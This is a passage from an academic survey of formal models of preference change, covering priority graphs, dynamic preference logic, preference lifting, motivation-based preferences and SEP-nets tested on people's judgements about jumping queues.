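| Step-free access added at the top | flat ≻ bungalow ≻ terraced house ≻ cottage ≻ villa |
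| Garden added at the bottom | terraced house ≻ cottage ≻ flat ≻ bungalow ≻ villa |
| Neighbourhood deleted | terraced house ≻ cottage ~ flat ~ bungalow ≻ villa |
| Quality deleted | cottage ~ flat ≻ terraced house ~ bungalow ≻ villa |
| Cost deleted | villa ≻ terraced house ≻ cottage ~ flat ≻ bungalow |

Adding a property at the top of the ranking divides the homes into those that have it and those that lack it, and leaves the order within each group unchanged. Adding one at the bottom can only break ties, while deleting the bottom property can only create ties. Deleting a property higher up can also reverse preferences. For example, without quality, neighbourhood decides between the cottage and the terraced house, so the cottage is preferred.

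Alice never has to choose which of her old preferences to give up, because the rule derives her new ranking from the new list of reasons. To make that choice, Cadilhac and colleagues needed a count of reversed statements and an order in which to give up preferences. Alice can also undo a change. When her leg heals, she deletes step-free access from the list and gets back her original ranking, including the tie between the cottage and the flat. If she had stored only the new ranking, she could not have recovered the original.

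Cadilhac and colleagues object that Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens assume a fixed set of outcomes, and that Liu's theory requires the modeller to know every possibility in advance, even if the agent does not. The objection is fair when applied to the mathematics, which defines a ranking over a given set, but weaker when applied to the ranked list of properties. If a sixth home comes on the market, Alice can rank it as soon as she knows which properties on her list it has.

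A person can also update the list after a discovery. The woman who discovers turmeric could add "is soup with turmeric" above "is fish". The list would then rank soup with turmeric first, fish second and plain soup last, an order that her CP-net did not fully determine.

### Beliefs about the properties

Alice may not know which properties a home has. De Jongh and Liu deal with this in *Preference, Priorities and Belief* (2009) by applying the list to her beliefs. Suppose she is considering three homes within her budget:

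| Home | What she believes about its quality | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| New house | good | bad |
| Terraced house | no opinion | bad |
| Cottage | poor | good |

She can treat the terraced house in several ways. If a home counts as good quality only when she believes it is, the terraced house ties with the cottage on quality and loses on neighbourhood, so the order is new house, cottage, terraced house. If a home counts as good quality unless she believes it is poor, the terraced house ties with the new house and the cottage comes last. She can also grade homes as believed good, undecided and believed poor, which gives the order new house, terraced house, cottage.

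Suppose she uses the first of these methods, and a surveyor then tells her that the terraced house is well built. The house moves from last place to a tie for first. Her list of priorities stays the same, so the model represents this as a change in her beliefs rather than in what she cares about. If she instead stopped caring about quality, her list would change and her beliefs would stay the same.

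The model does not represent degrees of belief. Alice either believes that a house is of good quality or she does not, so the model cannot compare a 70 per cent chance of good quality with a 95 per cent chance.

The list also does not show whether Alice wants a property as an end or as a means. She may like a good neighbourhood for its own sake, or want it only for the school, and her list would be the same either way. But if she learns that the school is closing, she has a reason to drop neighbourhood from her list only if she wanted it for the school. Even staying within budget is probably a means, since she wants to have money left for other things. A priority graph therefore explains her preferences between homes by her preferences for properties, but does not explain why she prefers those properties.

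The list also does not measure strength. Like an importance arc in a TCP-net, it shows that quality matters more than neighbourhood, but not how much more.

### Changing the ranking directly

Van Benthem and Liu, in *Dynamic Logic of Preference Upgrade* (2007), define operations that change a ranking of worlds without storing any reasons. Suppose a woman ranks an evening at the cinema first, at home second and at the theatre third, and a friend tells her, "Let's go out." The weaker operation, a suggestion, removes every preference for a world where she stays in over one where she goes out, and keeps her other preferences. The stronger operation places every world where she goes out above every world where she stays in, and keeps the old order within each group.

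| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Before | cinema ≻ home ≻ theatre |
| After the suggestion | cinema ≻ home and cinema ≻ theatre, with home and theatre incomparable |
| After the stronger upgrade | cinema ≻ theatre ≻ home |

Both operations correspond to changes in a priority graph. The stronger upgrade adds "going out" at the top, like step-free access on Alice's list. The suggestion adds it without ranking it above or below anything else. Staying home can then no longer beat the theatre, because only the theatre has this property and no higher-ranked property makes up for the difference.

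The logic lets us work out what will be true after an upgrade from what is true before it. In our example, the suggestion removes only the links from evenings out to better evenings in. The sentence "some evening at least as good as the theatre ends before ten" is therefore true after the suggestion if and only if, before it, some evening *out* at least as good as the theatre ends before ten. Rules of this kind translate every sentence about the new ranking into one about the old, so we can extend an axiom system for the original rankings to cover the changes.

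Without the reasons, however, the changes are hard to undo. Someone who now ranks cinema above theatre above home could have had any of three rankings before the stronger upgrade, with home first, second or last. The model also does not show why she accepted the change. She may have acquired a taste for going out, or she may think her friend will be hurt if she refuses, and the order changes in the same way in both cases. The order also contains no measure of strength.

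### Changing how to compare sets of outcomes

A ranking of worlds is not enough to determine which of two plans is better if each plan could lead to several worlds. Logicians use the term "lifting" for turning a ranking of worlds into a ranking of sets of worlds, and Lang and van der Torre's strong, optimistic and pessimistic readings are ways of doing this. Chang (2026) argues in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* that the way people lift their preferences can change while their ranking of worlds stays the same.

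The main example is an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when the results are described as lives saved, and the gamble when they are described as deaths. On Chang's account, people rank 600 survivors above 200 and 200 above none under both descriptions. When they think about lives saved, they compare the programmes' worst possible results, which favours the certain programme, but when they think about deaths, they compare the best possible results, which favours the gamble.

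A change in the ranking of worlds would not plausibly explain the switch. If people always compared worst results, they would prefer the gamble only if they ranked "no one survives" above "200 survive", which is absurd. Chang proves more generally that changing the ranking cannot always have the same effect as switching between two different lifting rules, provided that both rules agree with the ranking of worlds when each set contains just one world. If it always did, comparing sets with one world each would show that the ranking had not changed, so the two rules would have to be the same.

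The result is sound, but the explanation of the experiment leaves out the odds. If the gamble had a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, its best and worst results would not change, so people who compared only best results would still choose it. Few people would choose it, so people must also consider the probabilities.

Some lifting rules produce preferences that are not transitive or not reflexive. Suppose one set is at least as good as another whenever *some* world in it is at least as good as *some* world in the other. Then a set containing only a bad world is at least as good as a set containing the best and worst worlds, which is at least as good as a set containing only a good world. Transitivity fails because the set with the bad world is not at least as good as the set with the good one. If the rule instead requires *every* world in the first set to be at least as good as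 *every* world in the second, reflexivity fails because a set containing the best and worst worlds is not at least as good as itself.

Chang proves that no algorithm can decide, for every lifting rule, whether it preserves transitivity. But a large class of rules does preserve it, namely those that can be written in the form "the better set passes every test that the worse one passes". They do so for the same reason that van Benthem and Grossi's ranking by subsumption is transitive.

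In Chang's logic, the truth of a sentence depends on both a world and a lifting rule, and Chang gives a complete set of axioms for the logic. The model thus allows the lifting rule to change, as well as an agent's beliefs and her ranking of worlds. It does not represent her reasons for that ranking or how strongly she prefers one world to another.

### A fixed weighing of changing motives

Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2013), in *Where Do Preferences Come From?*, also derive preferences from properties, but in their theory the most important property does not have to determine the preference. An agent has a fixed way of weighing sets of properties against each other. Only some properties motivate her at any time, and her preferences change when the set of motivating properties changes.

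Let *M* be the set of properties that motivate an agent, *P*(*x*) the set of properties of option *x*, and ≥ the relation she uses to compare sets of properties. Then *x* is at least as good as *y* for her exactly when *P*(*x*) ∩ *M* ≥ *P*(*y*) ∩ *M*. She ignores the properties that do not motivate her and compares the options on the rest.

Suppose a man chooses among four lunches. At first he cares only about taste and price, but after a heart attack he also cares about his health.

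| Lunch | Motivating properties before | Motivating properties after |
|---|---|---|
| Burger | tasty, cheap | tasty, cheap |
| Salmon | tasty | tasty, healthy |
| Lentil soup | cheap | healthy, cheap |
| Chips | cheap | cheap |

Suppose he ranks the sets of properties in this order, from best to worst: tasty and healthy; healthy and cheap; tasty and cheap; tasty; cheap. Before the heart attack, his ranking of the lunches is burger ≻ salmon ≻ soup ~ chips. Afterwards, it is salmon ≻ soup ≻ burger ≻ chips. His way of weighing the properties has not changed, and he knew all along which lunches were healthy. By contrast, Bradley's rule for changes of taste requires new desirabilities as input.

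Dietrich and List show that preferences have this form if they satisfy two axioms:

1. If two options have the same motivating properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If additional properties come to motivate the agent, but neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options stays the same.

The first axiom implies that the man was indifferent between soup and chips before his heart attack. The second implies that he still prefers the burger to chips afterwards, since neither is healthy. It does not apply to salmon and soup, which are both healthy, so his preference between them could have changed. For instance, health might matter more to him in a cheap lunch that he can eat every day.

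The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when some fixed weighing relation generates them in every motivational state. It assumes that her preferences in each state are complete and transitive. It also assumes that if two sets of properties could each motivate her, so could the set of properties they share.

The main step of the proof shows that two sets of properties always compare the same way. Suppose *x* and *y* have the motivating properties *S* and *T* in state *M*, while *x′* and *y′* have the same sets *S* and *T* in state *M′*. Let *N* contain the properties that *M* and *M′* share. *N* includes every property in *S* and *T*, since these belong to both states. *x* and *y* have none of the other properties in *M*, so by the second axiom we can drop those properties without changing the preference between *x* and *y*. The same holds for *M′*, *x′*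 and *y′*. In state *N*, *x* and *x′* have the same motivating properties, so by the first axiom they are equally good, and so are *y* and *y′*. The agent must therefore rank *x* and *y* in state *M* as she ranks *x′* and *y′* in state *M′*.

The theory's generality makes its models large. Ten properties form 1,024 sets, and the agent must be able to weigh any two that might arise against each other. The theory also does not cover someone who starts with no view about two options and then forms a preference, because each of her rankings must be complete.

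Motivating properties may be means or ends. The man wants a cheap lunch to save money, and he may want a healthy one because he likes feeling fit or because he wants to live to see his grandchildren. The theory does distinguish learning from a change of motives, since learning that the burger is healthier than he thought would change *P*(burger) but not *M*. If he stops caring about price because of a pay rise, however, *M* changes even though his ends may be the same. The weighing relation only orders sets of properties, so it does not record strength of preference.

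### When may someone jump the queue?

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues bring reasons into CP-nets themselves. They wanted to represent people's judgements about when it is acceptable to break a rule, so that AI systems could learn to make similar exceptions. Their extension, the SEP-net, has three layers of variables: scenario, evaluation and preference. Scenario variables describe the situation, which the agent neither chooses nor ranks. Evaluation variables record how the agent assesses it, for example how much an action would harm other people. Preference variables work as in an ordinary CP-net, except that their parents can include variables from the other two layers.

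Awad and colleagues tested the idea by asking people about jumping queues. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue in one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one scenario, a customer eating soup has dropped his spoon and wants another. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, someone in the bathroom queue is about to vomit, or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

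For each scenario, participants judged whether it was acceptable to go to the front of the queue. They also rated, from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off), how this would affect the person jumping the queue, the first, middle and last people in it, and everyone in it combined. In addition, they estimated how well off people would be if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue, and how likely the situation was to arise. Half the participants gave their ratings before their judgements and half after, but the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios.

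The share of participants who approved of queue-jumping varied gradually from one scenario to the next. Participants neither rejected all queue-jumping nor agreed on simple exceptions, and their answers did not fit a rule that allows it for anyone who does not want the main service, such as the customer with no spoon. Awad and colleagues take the gradual variation as a first hint that people do not apply a simple rule. But the share can also vary gradually if each person applies a simple rule and those rules differ from person to person.

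The worse participants thought it would be if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue, the less likely they were to approve. This rating was the one most closely related to approval. The benefit to the queue-jumper had no detectable effect on approval, and judgements about the airport differed from those about the other two places.

Awad and colleagues then built SEP-nets from these data and used them to predict participants' answers. In the simplest version, each rating produces its own prediction, based on what most people who gave similar ratings in the same scenario had answered. The majority of these predictions wins, and the location breaks ties. In a later summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report these results:

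| Method | Accuracy | Training time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-net with tables | 78.7% | 22 |
| XGBoost | 78.7% | 109 |
| SEP-net with support vector machines | 78.3% | 259 |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 303 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 71.7% | 181,955 |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6,157 |

The SEP-net trains faster than XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, but only equals it in accuracy. The summary nevertheless describes the SEP-net as outperforming standard machine learning methods, and the other methods ran with their default settings. The published error rates imply that about 42 per cent of the answers were "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 58 per cent of the time. The SEP-net is clearly more accurate than that. But it keeps separate tables for each reason to jump the queue, so it cannot predict answers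 about a reason that was not in its training data. People can easily judge such new cases, and Awad and colleagues set out to capture that ability.

A SEP-net ranks two outcomes only if they share the same scenario and the same evaluations. It can therefore represent that the diabetic may go first and that a customer who wants another soda may not, but it cannot represent that letting the diabetic through is better than letting the other customer through. It also does not record how strongly a participant holds a view. The numbers in the ratings measure how much better or worse off people would be, and in the simplest version each rating counts as one equal vote.

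The ratings also mix beliefs with values. A participant who answers −20 for the first person in the queue may expect a long delay and consider it a minor nuisance, or expect a short delay and consider it a serious one. If she later answers −5, the rating does not show whether she has changed her mind about the delay or about how much waiting matters. A correlation between ratings and approval also does not prove that the ratings are her reasons for approving or disapproving. She may approve of queue-jumping first and then describe its effects as mild. The lack of an order effect does not rule this out, because she could decide while reading the scenario, before she answers any question.

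### Who chooses the reasons?

One objection to all these models is that the modeller decides what counts as a reason. Awad and colleagues wrote the evaluation questions, and they acknowledge that their coding of the "main service" is open to interpretation. For example, if a deli's main service is defined as whatever the cashier hands out, a customer who needs a spoon also counts as wanting the main service.

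A modeller who is free to choose the properties can fit any preferences. Properties of the form "at least as good as *z*" turn any ranking into a priority graph. In Dietrich and List's theory, a modeller can account for any switch from one ranking to another by giving each option two properties that no other option has. The first set of these properties motivates the agent before the switch and the second set afterwards, and the weighing relation copies the old ranking for the first set and the new ranking for the second. This satisfies both axioms but does not explain why the preferences changed.

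The reply is that a model rules out some preferences once the modeller has fixed the properties. Three yes-or-no properties distinguish eight kinds of home, which have 40,320 strict rankings. A buyer who goes strictly by a list of those three properties can have only 48 of these rankings, since there are six ways to order the properties and two possible preferences about each. If Alice chooses the villa over the bungalow, we know that staying within budget is not at the top of her list. The properties also help predict what she will think of homes she has not seen, whereas "at least as good as the cottage" does not. The modeller of a CP-net also has to choose variables, and that choice matters just as much.

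This reply shows that choices can expose an error in a list of reasons, but not that the properties on a successful list are the agent's ends. If every home in a good neighbourhood is also near a good school, "good neighbourhood" and "good school" predict the same choices. To find out which one Alice cares about, we would have to wait for a home that has only one of them, or ask her.
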